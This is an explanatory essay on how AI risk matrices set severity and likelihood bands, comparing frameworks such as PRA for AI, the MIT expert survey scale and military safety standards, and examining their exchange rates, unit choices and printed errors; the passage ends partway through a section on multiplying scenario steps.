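# Severity and Likelihood Bands in AI Risk Matrices: How They Are Set, Assigned by Reference Example, and Where They Fail

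## What a risk matrix is and why AI assessors use bands

A risk matrix is a table for grading possible harms. One side lists how bad a harm could be, the other lists how probable it is, and each cell holds a grade such as "low" or "high". Safety engineers have used these tables for decades, and people who assess artificial intelligence (AI) systems now use them too. An assessor needs only a range for each quantity, not an exact figure. These ranges are usually called bands, such as a probability "between 5% and 20%" or a severity of "between one and ten deaths".

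The EU's AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The word "combination" doesn't specify how to combine the two. The simplest way is to multiply them, so a 1% chance of losing €1 million gives an expected harm of €10,000, the average loss over many such gambles. But multiplication requires a number for each, and the Act also covers risks to fundamental rights, which have no agreed unit of measurement. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* treats this as a puzzle in the law itself, because the term "risk" implies quantification while rights call for a qualitative view.

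The phrase "risk level" also has a second meaning in EU law. The *Risk levels* page from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains how the AI Act sorts AI applications by level, with spam filters and computer games among those that carry few or no duties. The legal level applies to a kind of application, whereas an assessor using a matrix judges the risk level of a single scenario. A hospital can therefore rate a scenario in which a spam filter blocks urgent referrals as high risk, even though the filter is at the lowest legal level.

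### A small matrix at work

Suppose a city's benefits office runs a chatbot that answers questions about claims. The office has drawn up a matrix with three severity levels, measured in money that claimants lose, and three likelihood levels, measured over one year. (The office and its figures are invented for illustration.)

| | Minor (below €10,000) | Moderate (€10,000 to €1 million) | Major (above €1 million) |
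|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely (above 50%)** | Medium | High | High |
| **Possible (5% to 50%)** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Unlikely (below 5%)** | Low | Low | Medium |

The assessor begins with a scenario that ends in a specific harm, such as "After an update the chatbot gives out a wrong deadline for housing allowance, and claimants miss a payment before anyone notices." "The chatbot makes mistakes" is too vague to grade. The office estimates that 400 people would lose €300 each, or €120,000 in all, which falls in the moderate severity band. The assessor then judges the probability that losses of about that size occur within the year, rather than the probability that the chatbot ever gives a wrong date, which it almost certainly will. The team settles on one in five, so the likelihood level is "possible". In the matrix, the cell for "moderate" severity and "possible" likelihood gives a risk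 level of "medium".

Two of these steps depend on someone's choice. The table's designer chose to label this cell "medium"; the figures of €120,000 and one in five do not determine that label. The office must then decide what to do about a medium risk, which depends on how much risk it is willing to carry. Official guidance leaves room for both choices. The UK Ministry of Defence says the matrix is the technique its equipment projects use most often for this purpose, and tells teams to fit each element to their own situation. *Assessing likelihood and magnitude of impacts*, from the UK data protection regulator (ICO), offers a matrix for harms to children's rights and lets organisations use a different approach if it suits them better.

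### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The labels in a matrix look like measurements, but the comparisons they support depend on the type of scale. An ordinal scale, such as "minor, moderate, major", puts levels in order without specifying the distance between them. Places in a race are also ordinal, since the runner-up may finish a second or a minute behind the winner. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, and the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. On a ratio scale, such as money, deaths or probability, zero means none of the thing, so ratios make sense. A 40% chance is twice a 20% chance.

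A risk matrix converts ratio quantities into ordinal labels. This does little harm when the labels are words, but when they are numbers, people start doing arithmetic with them. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has teams that build or buy AI in the public sector score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. Multiplying treats a level-4 likelihood as twice a level-2 likelihood. But level 2 covers probabilities from 5% to 20% and level 4 covers 50% to 80%, so a level-4 risk is between 2.5 times (50% against 20%) and 16 times (80% against 5%) as probable as a level-2 risk, and 5.2 times as probable at the midpoints of the bands.

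The steps between levels are also unequal, so the scale is not an interval scale either. Going by midpoints, the move from level 2 to level 3 adds 22.5 percentage points and the move from 3 to 4 adds 30. The numbers show only the order of the levels. If the toolkit's designers renumbered the five levels 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11, the risks would stay the same, but their multiplied scores would change, and in some cases so would which of two risks ranks higher. This may be tolerable for deciding what a project team should discuss first, but the scores are a poor basis for claiming that a risk with a score of 12 is three times as serious as one with a score of 4.

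Printing the numerical limits of each band restores some of the information lost by using labels, because a reader who knows that "unlikely" means 5% to 20% can convert the label back to a probability range. People in the field often call a scale semi-quantitative when its levels are ordered and each is tied to a numerical range. The New Zealand government's *Using risk scales and matrices for your organisation* requires definitions because "high", "medium" and "low" alone do not tell people enough to assign a rating accurately. Under the same guidance, an organisation with approved quantitative methods should use those instead of a matrix.

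### From missile safety to AI

Military safety standards used severity and probability before they combined them in a matrix. McAllister and Turner's *Evolution of MIL-STD-882E* traces the American military's system safety standards back to a 1962 document on ballistic missiles. A 1966 specification extended the approach to aircraft, space and electronics, but had neither hazard levels nor a matrix. The first edition of MIL-STD-882, in July 1969, defined hazard levels. *MIL-STD-882A*, in June 1977, added probability and divided risk assessment into "hazard severity" and "hazard probability" in its contents list, but still had no table combining the two.

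The modern edition of the Department of Defense standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (revised 27 September 2023), has a matrix that pairs four severity categories, from catastrophic to negligible, with probability levels from frequent to improbable, plus a level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. Each pairing has a code made of a digit and a letter. For example, "3D" means marginal severity with remote probability, which the table grades as medium. Earlier practice gave each pairing a number from 1 to 20. The codes have the small advantage that people are unlikely to try to multiply them.

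The joint Australian and New Zealand standard AS/NZS 4360, published in 1995, helped spread risk matrices from weapons and machinery into general management. Much of the public sector's AI guidance comes from that wider tradition. The UK toolkit, for instance, adapts the Orange Book, the government's general guide to risk management, for AI projects. The matrix came to AI without the test records and failure data that engineers use with it, and no such data exist for the most serious AI harms.

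### PRA for AI and its case for bands

The most detailed attempt to work around that gap with bands is PRA for AI, a framework from the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), an American non-profit project. PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment, a method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold and estimate the probability of each course of events. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI systems, which can write code, hold a conversation and operate software. The assessment covers the harm a system could do to people, society or the biosphere, through misuse or its own behaviour.

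An assessor writes scenarios for each of the system's capabilities, areas of specialist knowledge and means of access to the outside world, and for each part of society it could damage. The assessor gives each scenario one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels, and a table converts each of the 54 pairings into a risk level from 0 to 9. To choose a level, the assessor weighs the evidence and compares the case with reference examples, which are known events or chances whose band is already fixed. The judged difference between the case and a reference example is called the "delta". Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

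The framework has a full written description, but the spreadsheet workbook that comes with it is still an early test version. PRA for AI's release table lists v0.9.1-alpha, dated 19 November 2024, as the newest release, with a successor expected in June 2025. The project's overview page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, points assessors to the same version.

AI assessors use bands partly because they lack the data for precise estimates. A motor insurer can count past claims. A nuclear analyst has few serious accidents to count, but can estimate the risk for a whole plant by combining the failure rates of parts such as valves and pumps. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that neither method works for advanced AI, because unprecedented events have no record and a neural network cannot be divided into components with their own failure rates. It may also fail in ways its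 designers never listed. Assessors are left with theory, test results and expert judgement. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* acknowledges that AI risk assessment has to rely more than most popular methods do on theory, analytical models and expert testimony. Such evidence may support a range such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, but a figure of 1.7% would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

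That is a good argument against point probabilities but a weaker one for bands with fixed edges. Wisakanto and colleagues liken their approach to probability bounds analysis, in which the analyst sets upper and lower limits from the evidence and carries them through the calculation. In a banded table, the designer sets the limits beforehand, and they don't change with the quality of the evidence. An assessor with a thousand relevant test runs and an assessor with a hunch can choose the same level. If an assessor thinks the probability could be anywhere from 1 in 50 to 1 in 50,000, no tenfold band can contain that range. The framework requires assessors to record the quality of their evidence and how far the estimate depends on their assumptions, but the level itself doesn't show either.

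Wisakanto and colleagues fault AI developers' responsible scaling policies, the documents in which companies set out what safeguards more dangerous models will need, for squeezing complicated risks into a few coarse categories. Their own method uses more categories and gives them numerical edges, which is a real improvement, but it still sorts risks into categories, so the criticism partly applies to it too.

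Other researchers think assessors should make more use of numbers. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* takes its model from WASH-1400, the 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that first applied probabilistic methods systematically to reactor safety. Before then, the case for reactors rested on a qualitative argument that physical barriers would stop any release, so even the worst accident would have effectively no consequences. The proposal comes with nine probabilistic models of AI-enabled cyber attacks, offered as a first attempt and open to criticism. The nuclear precedent suggests that a lack of past catastrophes does not by itself rule out numerical estimates. It is less clear whether assessors can estimate each step towards an AI catastrophe separately, even if the AI itself cannot be broken into components. This seems plausible for a cyber attack but much less so for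 a slow loss of trust in public institutions. The two approaches also overlap, since PRA for AI has assessors break a scenario into steps and estimate a probability for each.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) notes that there is little empirical evidence on catastrophic AI risk and that experts fall back on their best guesses. He accepts that those guesses may be the best evidence available, but points out that analysts have ways to handle uncertainty without asking for a probability. His point also applies to likelihood bands, because a band is still a probability estimate, though a less precise one.

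### What the EU's Code of Practice accepts

European regulators have not taken sides in this dispute. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that AI companies can use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. One part of it, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. Measure 3.4 of the chapter commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, using methods that are at least state of the art. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, qualitative or a mixture, and may be presented as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format.

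In the Code's examples, a risk score can be a single word such as "moderate" or "critical". A qualitative matrix entry can pair an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a quantitative one can pair a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. Two companies could therefore describe the same danger in formats the Code allows, one in words and the other in figures, and a regulator would have trouble telling which had reported the larger risk.

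The estimate also need not determine whether a company may release its model. Under Measure 4.1, companies normally set risk tiers and use them to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Companies must make the tiers measurable and define them by the model's capabilities, and they may also include risk estimates in the definition.

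## How severity levels are drawn

The designer of a severity scale has to decide where the limits fall for one kind of harm, such as deaths, and then how much of every other harm belongs on the same level. Designers make these decisions very differently. A loss of €120,000 to claimants was "moderate" in the benefits office's matrix. The same loss would be "minor" on a five-level scale from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). PRA for AI has no level for it, because the lowest level starts at $10 million.

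### PRA for AI's six levels

Wisakanto and colleagues define six Harm Severity Levels, from HSL-1 ("marginal but non-trivial") to HSL-6 ("globally catastrophic"). They set the levels in deaths first. HSL-1 begins at one death, and the other thresholds come from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34 and so on). They start with the eighth number, 21, and repeatedly multiply by the next number in the sequence. Each product, once rounded, marks the top of one level and the bottom of the next.

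| Level | Calculation of upper limit | Product | Rounded threshold | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HSL-1** | 21 | 21 | 20 | 20 |
| **HSL-2** | 21 × 34 | 714 | 700 | 35 |
| **HSL-3** | 714 × 55 | 39,270 | 40,000 | 57 |
| **HSL-4** | 39,270 × 89 | 3,495,030 | 3.5 million | 88 |
| **HSL-5** | 3,495,030 × 144 | 503,284,320 | 500 million | 143 |

Each band is wider than the one below it. An event at the top of HSL-1 kills about 20 times as many people as one at the bottom, but in HSL-5 the difference is a factor of 143. Events with 4 million and 400 million deaths therefore have the same level, while events with 15 and 25 deaths have different levels. HSL-6 has no stated upper limit. Extending the formula would put it at 117 billion deaths, about fourteen times the number of people alive, so in practice the world's population limits the top level to a factor of only about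 16.

### Whether cascades justify the widening

Wisakanto and colleagues say the widening reflects how AI harms can cascade through society, growing from a local incident into a threat to civilisation. For example, a faulty AI agent might shut down a power station, the blackout might stop water pumps and hospital equipment, and the resulting disorder might do more damage than the blackout itself.

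This is a good reason to include very large harms in the scale, but it doesn't explain why each band should span a larger multiple than the last. If each stage of a cascade made the harm ten times larger, levels with limits at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 deaths would match it. Widening bands match a cascade only if the multiplier grows from stage to stage, and Wisakanto and colleagues offer no data to show that it does. They also chose where to start in the Fibonacci sequence so that the thresholds would land on practical values, so the thresholds don't come from the formula alone. Assessors also already account for the cascade when they choose a level, because the framework has them rate the final outcome of a scenario, including any amplification along the way.

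A better defence of the wide upper bands would be that assessors can't estimate very large death tolls precisely. An assessor may be able to tell a scenario with 10 deaths from one with 100, but hardly anyone could say whether an engineered pandemic would kill 10 million people or 100 million. But wide upper bands also make the scale coarsest where outcomes differ by the most deaths.

The Fibonacci spacing also has little effect on most ratings. If the scale kept its thresholds of 20 deaths and 500 million deaths but spaced the others by a constant ratio, each threshold would be about 71 times the last: 20, 1,400, 100,000, 7.1 million and 500 million. The middle three are between 2 and 2.5 times as high as the ones Wisakanto and colleagues use. A disaster with 60,000 deaths would drop from HSL-4 to HSL-3, but most others would stay at the same level. Using six levels to cover everything from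 one death to the end of humanity has a much larger effect.

### From deaths to money and jobs

After setting the death thresholds, Wisakanto and colleagues translated them into "isolevels", their term for amounts of other harms that they treat as equally severe. Dividing each amount by the number of deaths at the same severity level gives the exchange rate that the table implies.

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Damage per death | Jobs per death |
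|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HSL-1** (marginal but non-trivial) | 1 | $10 million | 300 | $10 million | 300 |
| **HSL-2** (tragic) | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | $10 million | 300 |
| **HSL-3** (severe) | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | $10 million | 286 |
| **HSL-4** (devastating) | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | $1 million | 300 |
| **HSL-5** (extreme) | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | $10 million | 0.004 |
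| **HSL-6** (globally catastrophic) | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people cannot earn enough to live | $800,000 | n/a |

In the first three levels, one death counts as much as a $10 million loss. Wisakanto and colleagues don't say where this rate comes from, though it is in the same range as the figures US agencies use when they compare the cost of a safety rule with the lives it would save. In the jobs column, 300 people out of work for at least a year count as much as one death, which makes each lost job equivalent to about $33,000.

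Two entries break the pattern. At $10 million per death, HSL-4 should start at $400 billion, but the printed figure is $40 billion, probably because a zero is missing. With the printed figure, the top of the HSL-3 damage band is less than 6 times the bottom, and the top of the HSL-4 band is 875 times the bottom. With $400 billion, the ratios are 57 and 88, the same as for deaths. The table's examples also fit the higher figure. Hurricane Katrina is listed as an example of HSL-3, and the US government puts its damage at about $125 billion, well above $40 billion.

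The "15k+" unemployed at HSL-5 cannot be right either, since it is lower than the figures for HSL-3 and HSL-4. At 300 jobs per death, it should be about one billion. As printed, 20,000 redundancies would rank at the same level as the Second World War, one of the examples for HSL-5. Both figures remain in the current version of the paper. The mistake in the jobs column is too obvious to do much harm, but the one in the damage column could easily mislead an assessor. A scenario with $100 billion in losses is HSL-4 as printed but HSL-3 if the threshold is $400 billion, and that can change the final risk level by one or two steps.

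The break at HSL-6 looks deliberate. At $10 million per death, 500 million deaths would equal $5 quadrillion, roughly forty times what the world economy produces in a year. No event could destroy that much, so the designers had to lower the rate or give up on a money threshold for the top level. At the $400 trillion they chose, a death counts for less than a tenth as much in HSL-6 as in HSL-1.

The other rows cover geopolitical effects, economic damage, the environment and social disruption, and describe each level in words, without numerical thresholds. Destroying 1,000 acres of old-growth forest is HSL-1, the same level as one death. A row of further examples puts both Brexit and the Iraq War at HSL-4. The HSL-5 example of a pandemic "worse than Covid-19" conflicts with the death thresholds, because Covid-19 itself has killed more than seven million people by official counts and HSL-5 requires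 only 3.5 million.

### The MIT scale

MIT's five-level scale comes from a survey of 272 AI experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran it as a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasons. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, defines each level for ten kinds of harm.

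| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Negligible** | None to minor injuries | Below $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| **Minor** | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns |
| **Substantial** | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
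| **Severe** | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Institutions break down, authoritarian takeover |
| **Catastrophic** | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global collapse of democracy, or authoritarian rule that cannot be reversed |

The categories, but not the numbers, go back to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The 2023 framework in CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* helps analysts identify and describe harms but leaves their severity and spread to future versions. An older CSET classification included a field for overall severity. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two annotators rated each incident independently, and 16 incidents ended up as "unclear/unknown", compared with 12 as "moderate".

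*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to sort incident reports and rate their severity on a scale based on CSET's categories. According to an earlier version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which displays the results, the scale adds quantifiable criteria to make the ratings more objective. Saeri and colleagues adapted their survey scale from the work of CSET and Mylius.

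If "casualties" means deaths, the lower limits of the substantial level ($1 million and one death) and the severe level ($100 million and 100 deaths) both imply $1 million per death. The lower limits of the catastrophic level, $100 billion and one million deaths, imply $100,000 per death. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, or $10,000 per death. They then tested the scale on six experts, who thought aloud as they used it, and found the threshold too low because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They also noted that research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion or more, and raised the threshold to $100 billion.

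Saeri and colleagues left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, however, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level. They acknowledge the gap and give a $50 billion loss as an example. An expert who expected such a loss had to round it up to catastrophic or down to severe, and the answers don't show which they chose. Extending the severe level to $100 billion would have closed the gap without changing the new catastrophic threshold.

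The trouble in the pilot may have had a deeper cause, which is that the survey did not make clear whether severity meant the harm from one event or the total over time. The current version of MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* warns that its severity scale rates single incidents and so misses harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation. The survey used a scale of the same family for everything a risk might do over five years. An expert who added up the harm would rate a steady $20 billion of fraud a year as a catastrophe by 2030, even if no single fraud was large, while an expert who took the question to be about one event would rate the same fraud severe at most. A severity scale therefore needs to state which of the two it measures, just as a likelihood needs a stated period.

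### What counts as catastrophic

The table below applies both scales to the same harms and shows how much severity ratings depend on these choices. Each harm occurs alone, and HSL-4 begins at $400 billion rather than the printed $40 billion.

| Harm | PRA for AI | MIT scale |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths | HSL-2, tragic | Substantial |
| Loss of $50 billion | HSL-3, severe | No level |
| Loss of $150 billion | HSL-3, severe | Catastrophic |
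| 500,000 deaths | HSL-4, devastating | Severe |
| 2 million deaths | HSL-4, devastating | Catastrophic |
| 600 million deaths | HSL-6, globally catastrophic | Catastrophic |

The scales differ in how they rank harms as well as in the names they use. On the MIT scale, a loss of $150 billion is worse than 500,000 deaths, but in PRA for AI the deaths are worse. The rankings reverse because the scales equate deaths with money at different rates. The two harms are equal at $300,000 per death ($150 billion divided by 500,000). MIT's top level uses a lower rate than that, and PRA for AI uses a much higher one. Two assessors could therefore agree on every fact of both scenarios and still rank them in opposite orders because they used different tables.

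A low money threshold also makes the top level come up much more often. MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could do several kinds of harm. A risk is therefore catastrophic if it crosses the threshold in any one of the ten columns, and a bad hurricane season can do $100 billion of damage while killing far fewer than a million people. Katrina's damage alone would make it catastrophic on the MIT scale, the same level as human extinction.

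A statement such as "a 10% chance of catastrophe" is hard to interpret unless the threshold for catastrophe is given. Saeri and colleagues point out that they set theirs at one million deaths, while an earlier forecasting tournament on threats to humanity used 800 million and accordingly produced lower probabilities. They also warn that small changes in their definitions of the levels could have moved individual risks across the 10% line they use to report results.

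### Rights, democracy and trust

Many harms that people associate with AI can't be counted in units, as deaths, dollars and jobs can. OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives psychological harm as an example and adds that a harm's extent, whether it can be reversed and whether it may happen again also matter. A single count captures none of this. Counting the people affected, for example, gives the same result for a wrongful arrest that ends after an hour as for one that ends after ten years.

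Severity levels can be described in words instead of numbers. The Australian Government's *Risk consequence guidance table* does this for public services that use AI. If a technical fault briefly inconveniences people but doesn't stop anyone from using a service, the effect on accessibility is "insignificant". Limited, reversible barriers to access are "minor". An official can apply these descriptions without inventing a number, but still has to decide what "limited" means.

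Words also make it easy to overlook odd equivalences between columns. The MIT scale rates both an authoritarian takeover and a $100 million financial loss as severe, and both election interference and a $10,000 loss as minor. Few people would accept either equivalence if it were stated directly. Saeri and colleagues recognise the difficulty and ask how many deaths would equal systematic voter suppression. They suggest that irreversible authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths placed at the same level.

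PRA for AI has rows for wars, riots and the collapse of governments, but none for rights or trust. For intangible effects such as a loss of trust, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest structured expert judgement, including rough estimates built up from simpler quantities. They also supply example scenarios for each level, divided into harms caused by an AI system being too capable and harms caused by its mistakes. In one HSL-2 example, people in "a group of notable size" depend too much on the system and lose knowledge as a result. HSL-2 nominally starts at 20 deaths, but the example gives no figure for how many dependent people would be equivalent to that.

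Some harms have no suitable column. Saeri and colleagues included harm to AI systems themselves among their 24 risks, although none of the ten columns covered it. They told experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights, which many found difficult. The risk received low ratings, but Saeri and colleagues left it out of their main charts and cautioned readers not to conclude that the experts thought it unimportant. The scale also has no column for harm to animals.

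*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for the Council of Europe, takes a different approach to harms that have no unit of measurement. Designed for teams that build or use AI, it bases severity on two judgements: how grave the harm to a person's rights would be, and how many people it would affect. Suppose the benefits chatbot could either cause one family to lose its home or give 50,000 people an answer in needlessly insulting language. The first harm is much graver, but the second affects far more people. An assessor with a single column for rights would have to combine these facts before writing anything down, while separate judgements let the assessor record both first.

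The proposal also changes who judges severity. In PRA for AI and the MIT scale, the designers fix the exchange rates in advance. Under the proposal, the project team first uses a questionnaire to get a provisional idea of the risks and decide how much consultation the project needs. The team then reviews the severity of possible harms with the people whose rights are at stake. This lets the families who might lose their homes say how serious that would be. It also makes projects harder to compare, since two groups may judge the same harm differently. The proposal still needs an exchange rate, because combining gravity and numbers into one severity score requires deciding how many slight harms equal one grave harm.

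### Whether one scale can rank unlike harms

A critic of single scales would say that these exchange rates have no factual basis. No measurement could show that 300 lost jobs are as bad as one death, or that Brexit was as bad as the Iraq War. People disagree about these comparisons because they have different values, and a table that places both events at HSL-4 presents one set of values as a finding. On this view, it would be more honest to rate each kind of harm on its own scale and let readers weigh them.

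But separate scales only postpone the comparison. If the benefits office can fix only one fault this year, and must choose between a privacy leak and wrong deadlines, its choice will imply that one is worse, even if no one has written down a rate. Saeri and colleagues justify their rubric in a similar way. They needed estimates for many kinds of harm, so they had to use a common scale, and they chose the best one they could find.

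That reply is right about the final decision, but it doesn't follow that the exchange rate belongs in the severity table. Many decisions don't need an exchange rate. If one risk is worse than another in deaths, money and rights, it ranks higher whatever the rate. An organisation can also set a separate limit for each kind of harm and refuse any project that exceeds one of them. When a trade-off is unavoidable, it matters who makes it, because a minister who accepts a risk to civil liberties in return for fewer deaths can be questioned about it in parliament, and a spreadsheet designer usually can't.

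PRA for AI moves partway towards separate scales. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a single figure for a whole AI system hides important differences, so their report card shows risk levels for six areas of society, including governance, the economy, public health and the environment. But assessors use a common severity table before the results are divided up. A "7" for governance and a "7" for public health look comparable only because the table equates a given degree of political breakdown with a given number of deaths.

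Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study to reach consensus on what belongs at each level. This would probably identify the worst mismatches, such as the authoritarian takeover that shares a level with a $100 million loss. It is less clear why AI experts should make the final decision on how many lost jobs equal a death, because knowing how AI systems fail gives them no special authority on that question.

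A simpler precaution is to state the exchange rate and check whether a different one would change the ranking. The 500,000 deaths rank as worse than the loss of $150 billion if a death counts for more than $300,000. Most governments use a much higher figure when they assess safety rules, so an assessor can rank the deaths as worse with some confidence. There is no accepted rate for comparing a stolen election with a $10 billion fraud, so an assessor can only report the two separately and explain what each would involve.

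## How likelihood levels are drawn

Every probability is a number between 0 and 1, so likelihood scales don't need the exchange rate between deaths, money and jobs that severity scales do. But an assessor has to specify what the probability covers, such as one use of the system, one year of use or its whole working life. Changing that unit can move the same danger up several levels, and published scales don't always make the unit clear.

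### PRA for AI's nine levels

Wisakanto and colleagues define nine Likelihood Levels, from LL-8 for common events to LL-0 for things that are practically impossible. From LL-8 down to LL-1, each band covers a factor of ten. The table below pairs each band with one of their reference examples and adds the unit that the example uses. (Some of their examples belong in a different band.)

| Level | Probability | Reference example | Unit |
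|---|---|---|---|
| **LL-8** | 1 in 10 to 1 in 1 | Rolling a six | One roll |
| **LL-7** | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | A basketball professional makes 14 free throws in a row | One run of 14 shots |
| **LL-6** | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | A mediocre bowler bowls a perfect game | One game |
| **LL-5** | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | A natural pregnancy results in triplets | One pregnancy |
| **LL-4** | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A random person has albinism | One person |
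| **LL-3** | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | A poker player's first five cards are a royal flush | One hand |
| **LL-2** | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Lightning strikes a random person | One person for one year |
| **LL-1** | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | A dinosaur-killing asteroid hits the Earth | One year |
| **LL-0** | Below 1 in 1 trillion | Someone builds a perpetual motion machine | None |

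The lower limit of likelihood level *n* is 10^(*n* − 9), so LL-6 starts at 10^−3, or 1 in 1,000. This pattern breaks only below LL-1, where some very small probabilities have no level. The regular spacing makes the level numbers more informative than most ordinal labels. For example, a risk at LL-6 is between 10 and 1,000 times as probable as one at LL-4. No such general rule holds for the severity levels, because their bands widen towards the top.

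The top of the likelihood scale is certainty, which the table gives as "1 in 1". The limits in the main text are odds, with 1:1 to 1:10 for LL-8. Taken literally, odds of 1:1 mean a 50% chance, which would leave anything more probable without a level. For LL-7 and below, reading the limits as odds or as probabilities gives almost the same values.

Tenfold bands are coarse for common events. A developer who cuts the probability of a harm from 90% to 15% has made a large improvement, but both probabilities fall in LL-8. In the UK government's AI toolkit, they would be three levels apart. PRA for AI has only one level above 10%, where assessors can often use test results to tell risks apart, and six levels below 1 in 1,000, where they seldom have data. Dividing low probabilities this finely makes sense for catastrophes. With a million lives at stake, a probability of 1 in 1,000 means 1,000 expected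 deaths, and 1 in 100,000 means 10.

Wisakanto and colleagues say that moderately broad bands spare assessors the gruelling work of quantifying their uncertainty, but even modest uncertainty rarely fits inside one band. If an assessor's best guess could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the highest plausible value is nine times the lowest, and that range almost fills a tenfold band. If best guesses are spread evenly across the logarithmic scale, the range crosses a band edge about 95% of the time, so even an assessor with a fairly good idea of the probability will usually have two defensible levels to choose from.

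### The unit of a probability

In the main text of PRA for AI, a likelihood level is the probability that an outcome of a given severity occurs within the assessment's time frame. The introduction to the likelihood table instead explains "1 in 10" as a 10% probability "per attempt". The reference examples mix probabilities per roll, per hand of cards, per person and per year.

Time makes the smaller difference of the two. A harm with a 3% chance of occurring each year is LL-7. Over five years, the chance that it occurs at least once is 1 − 0.97^5, or 14%, which is LL-8, even though the yearly risk is the same.

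Switching between likelihood per attempt and likelihood per year can have a much larger effect. Suppose the benefits office's chatbot has a 1 in 2 million chance of causing a serious loss in any one conversation, which is LL-2. If it holds 400,000 conversations a year, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is about 18%, which is LL-8. Two assessors who agree on how the chatbot behaves would therefore differ by six levels if one rated a single conversation and the other rated a year.

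Wisakanto and colleagues almost certainly intend the time frame to be the unit. They tell assessors to convert any estimate for a different period to the standard one, and to consider how often each step of a scenario has an opportunity to occur. But an assessor who fills in the workbook with the likelihood table open could reasonably take "per attempt" literally.

The framework also does not fix the length of the period and gives one year and five years as examples. A period five times as long makes a small probability almost five times as large. If annual probabilities are spread evenly over a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale, about 70% of them move up a level in a five-year assessment. A company that assessed its model over one year would appear safer than a competitor that assessed an identical model over five. Assessors have to record the time frame in the log, but Wisakanto and colleagues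 do not list it among the items for the summary report card, which include the date, the system's version and the assessors' access to the system.

The formula for converting between periods assumes that the yearly risk is constant and that each year is independent of the others. Neither assumption fits AI systems well, because a company can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or release it to millions more people. If the 3% risk doubled each year, the five-year probability would be 68% instead of 14%. Both are LL-8, so the level would not show the difference. Assessors may also choose whether to cover a single build or a whole product series with its future versions, which changes what a five-year estimate means.

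Conversations aren't independent either. If an update gives the chatbot a wrong deadline, thousands of claimants may receive the same wrong answer. For a given average error rate, this clustering makes the probability of at least one error in a year lower than the formula gives, but years with any errors tend to have more of them. The assessor may then need a lower likelihood level and a higher severity level.

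The probability also has to refer to a particular outcome. For example, a faulty AI agent might have a 20% chance of causing a fatal accident during the period, with a 90% chance that such an accident would kill fewer than 20 people and a 10% chance that it would kill between 20 and 700. The smaller accident then has a probability of 18% (HSL-1 and LL-8) and the larger one 2% (HSL-2 and LL-7). PRA for AI lets assessors record several pairs of severity and likelihood levels for one scenario. But its instructions also call for "the highest estimated HSL and LL", and an assessor who took the highest of each separately would write HSL-2 and LL-8. That pair would put the probability of the larger accident at 10% or more, although the assessor's estimate was 2%.

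### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

When assessors estimate a scenario step by step, as PRA for AI requires, they judge each step on the condition that the earlier ones have happened. A simplified example from Wisakanto and colleagues has three steps:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if misused)

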